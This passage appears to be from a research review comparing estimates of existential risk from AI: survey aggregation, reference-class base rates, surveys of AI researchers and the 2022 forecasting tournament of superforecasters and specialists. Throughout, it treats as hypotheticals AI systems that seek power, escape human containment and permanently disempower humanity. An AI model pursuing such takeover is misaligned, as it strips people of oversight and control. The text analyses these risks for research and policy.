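Mixing different people's answers lowers the result further. In the three-step example, suppose half the respondents are optimists who say 10% at every step and half are pessimists who say 90%. Their totals are 0.1% and 72.9%, and the arithmetic mean of those is 36.5%, nearly three times the 12.5% that comes from shuffling their answers together. Real respondents are less extreme, but when Bates kept each person's answers together, the arithmetic mean still rose from 9.65% to 17.3%.

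The same 42 people's answers can therefore produce a headline estimate of 1.6% or 17%. The higher figure better summarizes what they believed, because it doesn't combine one person's optimism with another's pessimism. Bates's practical advice still holds after this correction. If the risk is probably small but might be very large, funders should spend more on finding out which it is.

### Base rates from reference classes

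The other method starts from past events. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by Freitas-Groff, collects base rates for AI from several reference classes. Each is meant as a starting point for people to adjust for how AI differs. The figures below cover the 50 years after superhuman AI arrives.

| Reference class | What it measures | Lowest | Weighted mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | Share of other species that die out | 0% | 6.7% | 67% |
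| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6% | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0% | 2.3% | 58.5% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of an incident that kills 8 billion people | 0% | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and supernovae | Chance of human extinction | 0% | 0.005% | 0.06% |

Someone who thinks of AI as a new species starts with a risk estimate more than a thousand times higher than someone who thinks of it as one more extinction threat. The classes also cover different kinds of events. Car recalls, for example, involve serious defects, which are not much like extinction.

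The choice of which species to count within a class matters just as much. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant example of a superior intelligence, the base rate is 50%. But the other great apes are also intelligent and, as far as Freitas-Groff knows, have caused no extinctions. Averaging over the eight species of great ape gives 6.25%, and averaging over about 450 species of primate gives 0.1%.

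A different weakness of the class of earlier inventions is that none has ever caused human extinction. Setting the base rate at zero would be far too confident, so Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical rule that assumes little about the rate at first and lowers the estimate with each invention that doesn't cause extinction. After *n* such inventions, the probability for the next one is 0.5/(*n* + 1), which is 6.3% after seven inventions and 0.6% after eighty. The estimate therefore depends on how many past inventions seemed threatening, and on whether they are counted singly or in broad groups. The rule also treats an invention that nearly ended humanity the same as one that people merely feared.

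Combining the classes gives an arithmetic mean of about 4% and a geometric mean of about 0.03% for extinction by 2070. Freitas-Groff's wider range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. A separate set of classes, which includes the share of resources that governments and corporations control, suggests that AI would come to control between 5% and 60% of the resources humans now have. Freitas-Groff expects the risk of existential catastrophe to lie between the extinction and takeover figures. Ord's 10% would fit that range, as would 1% or 30%.

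Critics call this sort of exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep responding with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. On these figures, people who reach a high estimate mostly rely on the comparison with humans and other animals, which is where Ord also began.

### What asteroids have that AI lacks

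Asteroid risk can also be calculated as a chain of steps, but most of the inputs come from measurements. Small asteroids hit the Earth often enough for scientists to count them. Craters and telescope surveys show how much rarer larger asteroids are, and an object's mass and speed determine the energy of the impact. If an asteroid ten kilometres across hits about once in 100 million years, the chance in any one century is about one in a million. Astronomers can also track each of the largest nearby asteroids to check whether it is on course to hit the Earth.

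People mainly have to use judgment at the last step, to decide whether such an impact would end humanity or only kill a great many people. But even if extinction were certain after an impact, the risk from asteroids of that size would be one in a million per century, because that is the measured chance of an impact. Carlsmith's chain has no measured step like this, so his reviewers could put the fifth premise anywhere from 0.5% to 95% without contradicting any measurement. There are also no small AI takeovers from which to estimate how often large ones should happen. Using the low base rate for known extinction threats as a guide to AI assumes that an unmeasured danger is about as small as the measured ones.

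Every input to an AI chain is a judgment, so the total can't be better informed than the inputs. But splitting an estimate into steps makes the judgments easier to challenge and revise. If people build the systems Carlsmith describes, anyone who accepts his other five numbers can replace his 65% with 100%, which raises the total to about 8%. The chains also show which question divides people most. Fodor, Thorstad and the superforecasters all disagreed sharply with Carlsmith about whether AI systems that sought power would permanently get it. In Bates's survey, the self-described experts differed from the other respondents mainly on the same point. The experts put the chance that people would fail to contain a misbehaving system at about three in four, while the others put it at about one in two.

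## Surveys of specialists and the charge of a narrow pool

Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 and Carlsmith's of 5% are each one person's judgment, though Carlsmith divided his into six parts. Surveys can show whether other people who know the subject agree. They have covered small groups that work on existential risk full time and thousands of AI researchers, most of whom don't work on it full time. The groups that work most closely on existential risk tend to give the highest estimates.

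In the table below, the 2008 figure comes from a database of estimates that Aird (2020) compiled, and the 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). All the answers are medians except Samotsvety's, which is a pooled estimate.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 59 leaders in the field of existential risk (2026) | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
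| 44 people working on long-term AI risk (2021) | A drastically worse future because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended | 30% |
| 11 members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) | Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, if no catastrophe comes before advanced AI | 25% |
| Participants in an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks (2008) | Human extinction by 2100 from superintelligent AI | 5% |
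| 1,321 published AI researchers (2023) | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment from AI advances | 5% |
| 655 published AI researchers (2023) | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| 661 published AI researchers (2023) | The same, through human inability to control AI | 10% |

### From the inner circle to the wider field

The 59 leaders attended the Summit on Existential Security, which the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for prominent people in the field. They answered in February 2026, giving estimates from 5% to 95%, with a mean of 34%. The organisers' question did not mention AI, so the answers also cover nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Respondents read "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human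 preferences still had a major influence. The 25% is therefore not an estimate of existential catastrophe from AI in Ord's sense.

The organisers chose whom to invite and published only the answers of people who agreed to share them. A critic objected that the invitations favoured one camp and that attendees had read memos by its leading members. One organiser accepted that an event on existential risk selects for people concerned about it, but thought many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

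Samotsvety recruited its members mainly for their accuracy on public forecasting sites. Eli Lifland, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, collected their estimates, dropped the highest and the lowest, and took the geometric mean of the odds. Individual estimates ranged from 3% to 91.5%. To reduce concerns about in-group bias, he also pooled the estimates of the five members who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before they joined. Their combined estimate was 14%, a little over half the full group's figure, though five people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

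Thorstad cited the Oxford participants' 19% estimate for extinction from all causes. The same participants put the risk from weapons made with molecular nanotechnology at 5%, equal to their estimate for superintelligent AI. Twelve years later, Ord put the combined risk from nanotechnology and several other dangers at 1 in 50. The dangers such a group fears most depend partly on what its members are discussing at the time.

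The AI researchers are a much wider pool. Katja Grace leads these surveys for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 her team wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and offered each $50. Of the 18,459 with working addresses, 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. Each respondent saw one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random.

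The median answer to the version about losing control was 10%, twice the median for the general version. The general version's median should be at least as high, because any catastrophe from loss of control is also a catastrophe from AI advances. No respondent saw both versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the two medians cannot both be right. The means, at 14% to 19%, were much higher than the medians because some respondents gave very high numbers.

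Earlier editions in 2016 and 2022 also produced medians of 5% or 10%. Respondents in 2022 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey that date moved up to 2047, but the risk figures hardly changed. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics, Grace wrote that she had run a fourth edition in 2024 but had not yet released the results.

Headlines reported the 2023 survey result as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. But the question also covered permanent disempowerment. Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% respondents assigned to literal extinction, and that the share may be low.

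A team at University College London ran a still larger survey, asking over 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" According to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only about 3% named existential risk, while more named malicious use (11%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). This doesn't necessarily contradict Grace's survey, since someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation. Grace's respondents appear to have felt much the same, since 86% of them thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

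### Why the pool might lean high

People who fear AI are more likely to study it, and the 2022 tournament shows signs of this. About 42% of its specialists had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the specialists gave AI a much higher chance of causing extinction. The effect can be far stronger in groups that anyone may join. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer from an audience at Harvard was between 40% and 60% before the event began. AI researchers had given a median answer of 5% to a similar question. The organisers had changed the wording slightly and more than two years had passed, but self-selection probably explains much of the gap.

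These comparisons do not show whether studying the risk makes people worry or worried people choose to study it. In Grace's survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9%, and those who had thought little gave 5%. Grace and colleagues accept that they cannot tell which explanation is right. Some of the low estimates from the wider field may come from people who have never encountered the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety.

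Worried people may also be more willing to answer a survey, especially if the invitation reveals its subject. Before Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* came out, he and Vincent Müller surveyed prominent AI researchers and told them the results would appear in it. In the invitation, reproduced in Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), they urged people to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided", but a recipient who found the topic silly could still guess the survey's subject. Grace's invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress.

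People who make these estimates also influence one another. Aird warns that the numbers in his database are unlikely to be very independent, because many of the people behind them had seen each other's figures or talked at length. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, described his estimate of about 5% as his opinion before he took other people's views into account. Paul Christiano, also an AI safety researcher, thought that failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, but added, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number." Readers who see a figure like that listed beside Ord's 10% can mistake it for confirmation.

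The tournament's organisers gave participants a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. One reader of the results suspected that this list had kept the specialists' estimates from falling. A participant who had put the risk of extinction at 22% suspected that it had instead kept estimates down, because others took Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's similar figure as the "doomer" position and did not want to look crazier by going above it. Anchoring can explain why estimates cluster, but it doesn't by itself explain why they are high.

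Kauk (2026) reports an extreme case of clustering in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Kauk put Grace's general question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. If so, the 241 answers add little evidence beyond the writing the models were trained on. The same problem arises, to a lesser degree, with people who have all read the same few reports. Most of Samotsvety's forecasters had read or at least skimmed Carlsmith's report, and the group had spent several weekly meetings discussing it.

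Finally, people may give high estimates to show that they belong to a group. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that this seems to have happened in the AI safety community, but they give no data. It is less likely to affect Grace's results, because her respondents answered anonymously. Attendees at the 2026 summit leaned slightly towards giving misaligned AI a smaller share of the field's resources, and strongly towards giving more to the danger that people use AI to seize power. This would be surprising if they had given high estimates mainly to show loyalty to the fight against misaligned AI.

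The absence of sceptics may distort the picture more, because lists of published estimates leave out many of the people who would give the lowest ones. Gathering estimates from different groups, titotal found plenty of surveys of worried people but none of sceptics, who often refuse to give a number. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, has said only that AI is less likely than an asteroid to cause extinction.

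### How far apart the answers are

The tournament's estimates differed more within groups than the medians did between groups. Using the raw data, titotal plotted each forecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten. Excluding those who answered zero, the highest of the 88 superforecasters' estimates was 100 billion times the lowest. Apart from two much lower answers, the 29 AI specialists' estimates were spread fairly evenly between about 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. The estimates of the 15 general existential-risk specialists were closer together but still differed by a factor of ten or more.

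A logarithmic scale makes some of this disagreement look more important than it is. It places 1 in a billion as far from 1 in a million as 1 in 1,000 is from certainty, yet a government would treat the first two risks alike. The disagreement among the AI specialists matters far more, because their estimates range from a risk that many people would tolerate to one that would justify almost any precaution.

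The summit's 59 respondents gave estimates from 5% to 95%, which also counts against the idea that people in this field simply repeat a shared number. But selection could easily produce a wide range with nothing below 5%, since someone who put the risk at 1 in 10,000 would have little reason to spend a career on it, while someone who put it at 10% or 90% would.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

Alongside the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed members of the public. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. Another version of the survey first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median in that version was below 1 in 10 million, nearly six orders of magnitude lower.

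The researchers changed two things at once, so the result does not show whether the examples or the format mattered more. The examples could have lowered answers by making tiny numbers seem normal. But the percentage format also influences answers, because people mostly use percentages for chances between about 1% and 99%. An employee of the institute wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be weaker among specialists, who already had considered views, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities, but the team had not tested either group.

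Verbal scales, by contrast, make the public appear more worried. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44% of respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would cause the end of the human race, while the tournament's public sample gave a median estimate of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. The poll set no deadline, but that hardly explains such a large difference, which suggests that a pollster could get public support for almost any figure by changing the question format.

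Specialists give nearly all their estimates of AI risk as percentages, so "5%" may just be their way of writing "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt this. Someone who meant one in a million would presumably round to 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they also meant tiny numbers. People who have thought more about AI have had more chances to compare it with other rare events, yet they give somewhat higher estimates. And even if many people do use percentages this way, the lower answers are not necessarily better.

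The second reply is a better defense of the mean than of the median. On each version of Grace's question, at least 41% of respondents gave a chance of 10% or more. Suppose they all meant it, but everyone who gave less than 10% really meant less than 1%. On the general version, the median would then fall from 5% to below 1%, while the mean would fall from 16% to no lower than about 10%.

For now, percentage answers are better evidence of who is more worried than of how large the risk is. If two groups answer the same question in the same format, the format probably affects both, so the gap between them is still informative. But nobody has shown that a specialist who writes 5% would also write "1 in 20" after seeing a list of rare events.

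### Do outsiders agree?

Defenders of the high estimates reply that selection can also lower survey estimates. A person who thinks advanced AI will probably end in disaster may refuse to help build it, and so never publish at an AI conference. Those who do publish often have careers that depend on the technology. There is some evidence that Grace's sample under-represents worried people in one respect. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and they gave a median of 10%, against 5% for those from Europe and North America.

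Other gaps in participation affect the results differently. Women were about two-thirds as likely as average to take part and expected less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad. For the 2024 edition, Grace let people who declined say why. Only 12 did, and two of them said they feared consequences of such research, such as advocacy for slowing AI down or less attention to present-day problems. People with those objections probably tend to give low estimates, so their absence would raise the result.

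Experts in every field are also self-selected. Seismologists presumably find earthquakes more important than most people do, and nobody dismisses their estimates for that, but seismologists can check their forecasts against the earthquakes that follow. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about elections, arguing that if a community of forecasters always leaned towards the incumbent, a few elections would expose the bias. No such record exists for AI catastrophe, so a bias from selection could last indefinitely.

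A stronger reply is that researchers outside the community of people who worry about existential risk also report a risk well above zero. Grace's survey is the main evidence. It is not entirely independent of that community, since Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, paid for it. Grace answers that money for such work is easy to find, and that much of the survey's funding went to the $50 payments, which were meant to reduce bias. The respondents were mostly outsiders, with only about 10% saying that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs.

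The difficulty is that 85% of those invited did not respond. Grace has shown that few people left because of the questions, since 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. About 15% of those who saw the opening pages left without answering, but extinction came up only on the third page. In 2022 she also tried invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about AI. She saw no systematic difference in response rates, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

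*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares respondents with non-respondents for a 2019 survey that had a 20% response rate. It reports that respondents were less cited and more likely to work in universities, but finds no sign of a serious bias.

This kind of check covers only public traits, such as citations and employers. It can't detect the more important bias, which would arise if people who didn't answer held different opinions about AI risk from those who did.

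One can still work out how large the bias would have to be. In the 2023 survey, about 58% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more, assuming AI comes to outperform people at every task. The table shows what share of all the invited researchers would hold that view if those who held it had been more likely than the others to respond.

| How much likelier they were to respond | Share of all invited researchers who hold the view |
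|---|---|
| Equally likely | 58% |
| 1.4 times | 49% |
| 2 times | 41% |
| 5 times | 22% |
| 10 times | 12% |

If worried researchers were even modestly more likely to respond, the true median could be below 5%. But it is hard to believe that the bias was large enough to make them a tiny minority of the field. If they were ten times as likely to respond as other researchers, about 72% of them would have had to respond, against 7% of everyone else. The survey therefore supports a weaker claim, that a substantial minority of published AI researchers, and perhaps a majority, see a risk of at least 5%. This is enough to support Grace's main point, that people who work in AI are not all confident that it is safe.

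Her best evidence against a large bias is that respondents who had thought little about the subject also gave a median of 5%. They are very unlikely to have taken part because they were worried about AI. But they remembered the topic coming up in conversation a few times at most, so their answers are very weak evidence of how dangerous AI is. They also seem the most likely to have written 5% when they only meant "unlikely".

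## The 2022 tournament of superforecasters and specialists

Most surveys ask people for a number once, with no discussion and no reward for accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute hoped to get more careful answers from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI, nuclear war, biology, climate change or existential risk in general. (Hadshar gives these totals the other way round, but also counts 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80.)

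Ezra Karger, an economist and the institute's research director, explained the tournament's purpose to Rodriguez and Harris in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Many people cited Ord's table, but it contained one philosopher's forecasts on several subjects that he did not know equally well. Karger and Philip Tetlock found no systematic attempt to ask a large group about all these risks in the same words. The team spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" covered everything from people finding AI annoying to human extinction.

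### Stages and prizes

Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, and revised their answers. In the third stage, the organisers merged teams of the two kinds, and the members argued and revised again. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could update once more. Everyone answered the questions about existential risk, plus a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions on matters such as the cost of the largest AI training run. Participants had to write down the reasons for their forecasts.

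The organisers set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule. They also paid cash prizes to the participants whose comments and explanations were voted most helpful by their teammates.

About 500 people applied to take part, and staff used their publications and work history to decide who counted as a specialist. Karger calls the result a convenience sample, made up of people who were willing to spend four months on the project. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cites dropout rates of 51% for the specialists and 19% for the superforecasters. Karger thinks the dropouts make it hard to measure how far people changed their minds, but matter little for the final figures, since those who stayed hardly changed their forecasts. That reasoning holds only if the specialists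 who left had much the same views as those who stayed.

### Reciprocal scoring

An ordinary scoring rule is of little use for a question about 2100, because the answer will come too late to reward forecasters. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) lists slow feedback as one reason that normal tournaments are poorly suited to this subject. The institute instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers.

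Suppose a forecaster loses prize money in proportion to the squared distance between their prediction and the median answer of a team whose forecasts they can't see. If that median is 2%, someone who predicted 7% loses 25 times as much as someone who predicted 3%, because they were off by five percentage points instead of one, though neither has learned anything about AI. The hope is that if forecasters expect the other team to be careful and well informed, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the true one.

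*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can fail. Anna, Bob and Charlie must each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. Answering zero takes no effort, a quick web search gives 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. Any of the three answers can be stable. If Anna and Bob both say zero, Charlie gains nothing by doing the modelling, because saying 500 million would lose the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group always does the modelling, and expect their own modelling to produce the same number, they do best by modelling too.

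That last condition is a problem for AI risk. In the paper's formal model, a forecaster gives some weight *α* to being right and some weight *π* to matching the others. The forecaster's best report is then:

(*α* × own estimate + *π* × expected answer of the others) / (*α* + *π*)

If everyone has unbiased evidence about the same quantity, a forecaster expects the others to agree on average, so reports an honest estimate. But forecasters who know that they disagree will move their answers towards what they think the others believe. For example, a specialist who believes the risk is 20% and expects the others to say 1% would report 10.5% if the two figures were weighted equally.

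The tournament avoided this problem by asking participants for three numbers on each existential risk question: their own belief, a prediction of the superforecasters' answer and a prediction of the specialists' answer. Only the two predictions counted for reciprocal scoring. The published medians are mainly of people's own beliefs, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that those had no such incentive. Hadshar lists the incentives as an advantage over ordinary surveys, but they could improve these medians only indirectly, by giving people a reason to study the subject.

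Reciprocal scoring seems to work for short-run questions. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 members of the public to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win prizes for accuracy, a second for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third only by lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which covered the whole range that each person thought likely, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better than the second group. However, the panel's superforecasters had a good record on short-run questions, and nobody has such a record for events in 2100.

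### What the two groups answered

The table gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and 29 or 30 AI specialists.

| What AI causes | Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
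| | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The specialists' estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction by 2030 is 200 times as high. The disagreement is partly about timing, because the specialists placed more than a third of their total risk for the century before 2050, while the superforecasters placed less than a tenth of theirs in that period.

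The groups were closer on how likely an AI catastrophe would be to end in extinction. The specialists' median probability of extinction was a quarter of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was nearly a fifth. Ratios between medians are only a rough guide, but these suggest that the groups mainly disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all.

Both the specialists and the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%. Karger thinks they agreed because there is a historical record to work from. But nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, while superforecasters put it at 0.074%. The specialists' figure is about seven times as high, almost the same ratio as for AI, so whatever divides the two groups is probably not specific to AI.

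The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological risks. Karger suggests that people may differ about how fragile the world is, that some may be too gloomy or too cheerful, or that they may expect advances in AI to make the other dangers worse. The tournament's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

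Months of argument did little to resolve the groups' disagreement. The specialists' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% in the first stage to 3% by the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points halved, but the specialists' estimate was still about eight times as high, and the change in the medians is hard to interpret because some participants dropped out.

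Individual answers varied far more than the medians. The hundred-billion-fold range that titotal found among the superforecasters depends on two people's answers. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* avoids the extremes by comparing the 95th percentile of all participants' answers with the 5th. After converting the forecasts to yearly risks and leaving out zeros, it gives a ratio of about 489,000 for extinction from AI, against about 5,800 for extinction from nuclear war. Seven people, six of them superforecasters, put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero, which no evidence about AI could justify.

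The confidence intervals around the medians do not show this disagreement. For extinction from all causes, the upper end of the superforecasters' 95% interval is only about twice the lower end. That interval measures how precisely the tournament estimated the median superforecaster's answer, so adding more superforecasters would narrow it without providing any more information about the risk.

### The people who best predicted others

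Participants who were good at predicting other people's answers, as measured by their reciprocal scores, tended to give lower risks. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by this score (16 people), the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI specialists (only five people), it was 0.24%, less than a tenth of the median for all AI specialists. The median for catastrophe from AI was 1.82% among these superforecasters and 3% among these specialists.

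If people who are better at predicting other forecasters are also better at predicting the distant future, these lower figures deserve extra weight. Hadshar notes some evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds for long-range ones. The superforecasters' advantage also came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, since the two groups were about equally good at predicting the specialists. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts, so they may simply know one another's opinions better.

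People who give high estimates could also score badly even if they are right about AI. In their 2025 journal paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues report that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Someone who puts the risk at 30% and wrongly assumes that other informed people agree loses points for misjudging them, whatever the real risk is.

The same proponents made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who seek evidence for their views when they face little risk of embarrassing feedback. But someone who sincerely expects dangerous AI systems to arrive in the 2040s would also give ordinary forecasts for the 2020s and alarming ones for 2100. Results so far can't settle which explanation is right, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters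 get right and wrong* found no link between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk.

### What if AGI arrives by 2070?

In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters and 23 AI specialists estimated the chance of extinction if AGI arrives by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or that transform the world about as much. The first row below gives the same people's tournament forecasts for comparison, though only 21 of the 23 specialists had made one.

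| Question | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate of extinction from AI if they assume AGI arrives. But the survey question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked about human extinction and did not require AI to be the cause. In the main tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from all causes by 2100 was already 1%. Some of the apparent increase may therefore come from counting other causes.

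The groups still disagreed when they assumed AGI, with the specialists' risk estimate for 2100 six times as high as the superforecasters'. Both groups expected rapid progress. Their median dates for an "advanced AI" system, which the tournament defined by a long list of abilities, were 2046 for the specialists and 2060 for the superforecasters. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* likewise reports much more agreement about near-term AI than about AI's risks.

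The two groups disagreed more about what such systems would do to the world. The specialists gave a 25% chance that the global economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% or 3%. Karger thinks this helps explain the gap in their risk estimates. If society absorbs new AI slowly and under regulation, people have more time to notice what is going wrong.

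### A fair comparison with Ord

Ord's 10% is about 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but he was estimating a broader outcome over a longer period. The extra time makes little difference, because the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI rises by only 0.35 percentage points between 2050 and 2100. At that rate, it would reach about 0.5% by 2120.

The broader outcome is harder to adjust for, because the tournament did not ask about permanent loss of control without mass death. The closest evidence comes from Good Judgment's superforecasters, who gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 3% chance of extinction by the same date, on the same assumption. The surveys were separate and worded differently, but the comparison suggests that including the broader outcome might double the figure. Doubling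 0.5% gives 1%, which is still a tenth of Ord's estimate.

On this rough calculation, differences in definitions and dates explain some, but not most, of the gap between Ord's estimate and the superforecasters'. They would explain the rest only if superforecasters thought a bloodless takeover, or some other unrecoverable disaster short of extinction, was many times more likely than extinction.

Ord's figure is also one person's estimate, while the tournament's figures are medians of many people's. Ord averaged over a wide range of possible levels of risk, so the chance that the risk is very high raises his estimate. A median doesn't depend on how high the answers above it are. If five forecasters say 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 3% and 30%, their median is 0.4% but their mean is 6.7%. As with Bates's survey, the mean is the better guide for someone deciding what to do, but in this example one forecaster's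 answer accounts for almost all of it.

Set beside individual answers, Ord's 10% would have been quite ordinary among the AI specialists but unusually high among the superforecasters.

### Is AI still the greatest risk?

Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between the main risks, though not on their size. But their figures for AI and nuclear war are not in the same ratio.

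| Whose estimate | Outcome | AI | Nuclear war | Ratio of AI to nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
| Superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 5.1 |
| Specialists in each field | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 5.5 |
| Superforecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 0.5 |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but much less likely to cause extinction if it did. Dividing their median probability of extinction by their median probability of such a catastrophe gives nearly one in five for AI and about one in fifty for nuclear war. By these estimates, AI is the higher priority for someone whose main concern is human extinction, but a government that mainly wants to protect people alive today would put nuclear war first.

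Even for extinction, the superforecasters' five-to-one ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk is much easier to outweigh than Ord's ratio of a hundred to one. Suppose a donor believes that a given sum would remove ten times as large a share of the risk from nuclear war as of the risk from AI. On the superforecasters' figures, the donor should give to work on nuclear war. On Ord's, AI would still be the better choice by a factor of ten.

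Ord's larger ratio may be right for the outcome he has in mind, which includes a takeover that leaves most people alive. But that outcome also includes a nuclear war from which civilisation never recovers, even if some people survive.

Compared with Ord, the superforecasters rated AI as less dangerous relative to nuclear war but more dangerous relative to engineered pathogens. They gave a 0.01% chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen and put the risk from AI at 38 times that level, while Ord's estimate for AI was only three times his estimate for engineered pathogens. The institute asked about engineered pathogens only in the follow-up survey, because some funders feared that discussing them would spread dangerous information.

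Both groups still gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers' time. A third question asked them to divide $50 billion as if nobody were yet spending anything on these risks. The specialists again put AI first, but by the end of the tournament the superforecasters gave more to nuclear war. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters thought AI deserved less money in total but was underfunded at the time. If so, their answer to the $10,000 question reflects how little the world was spending on AI safety in 2022, and would change as that spending grew.

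### Why forecasters went high or low

Each team summarised its members' arguments in writing. One dispute was over whether very capable AI would come soon enough to matter. Those who gave low estimates doubted that larger versions of existing systems would be enough, and noted that enthusiasts had often been wrong about AI before. Those who gave high estimates cited recent systems that had gained abilities nobody had programmed into them. The evidence so far favours the second group, because AI has advanced faster than most participants, especially the superforecasters, expected.

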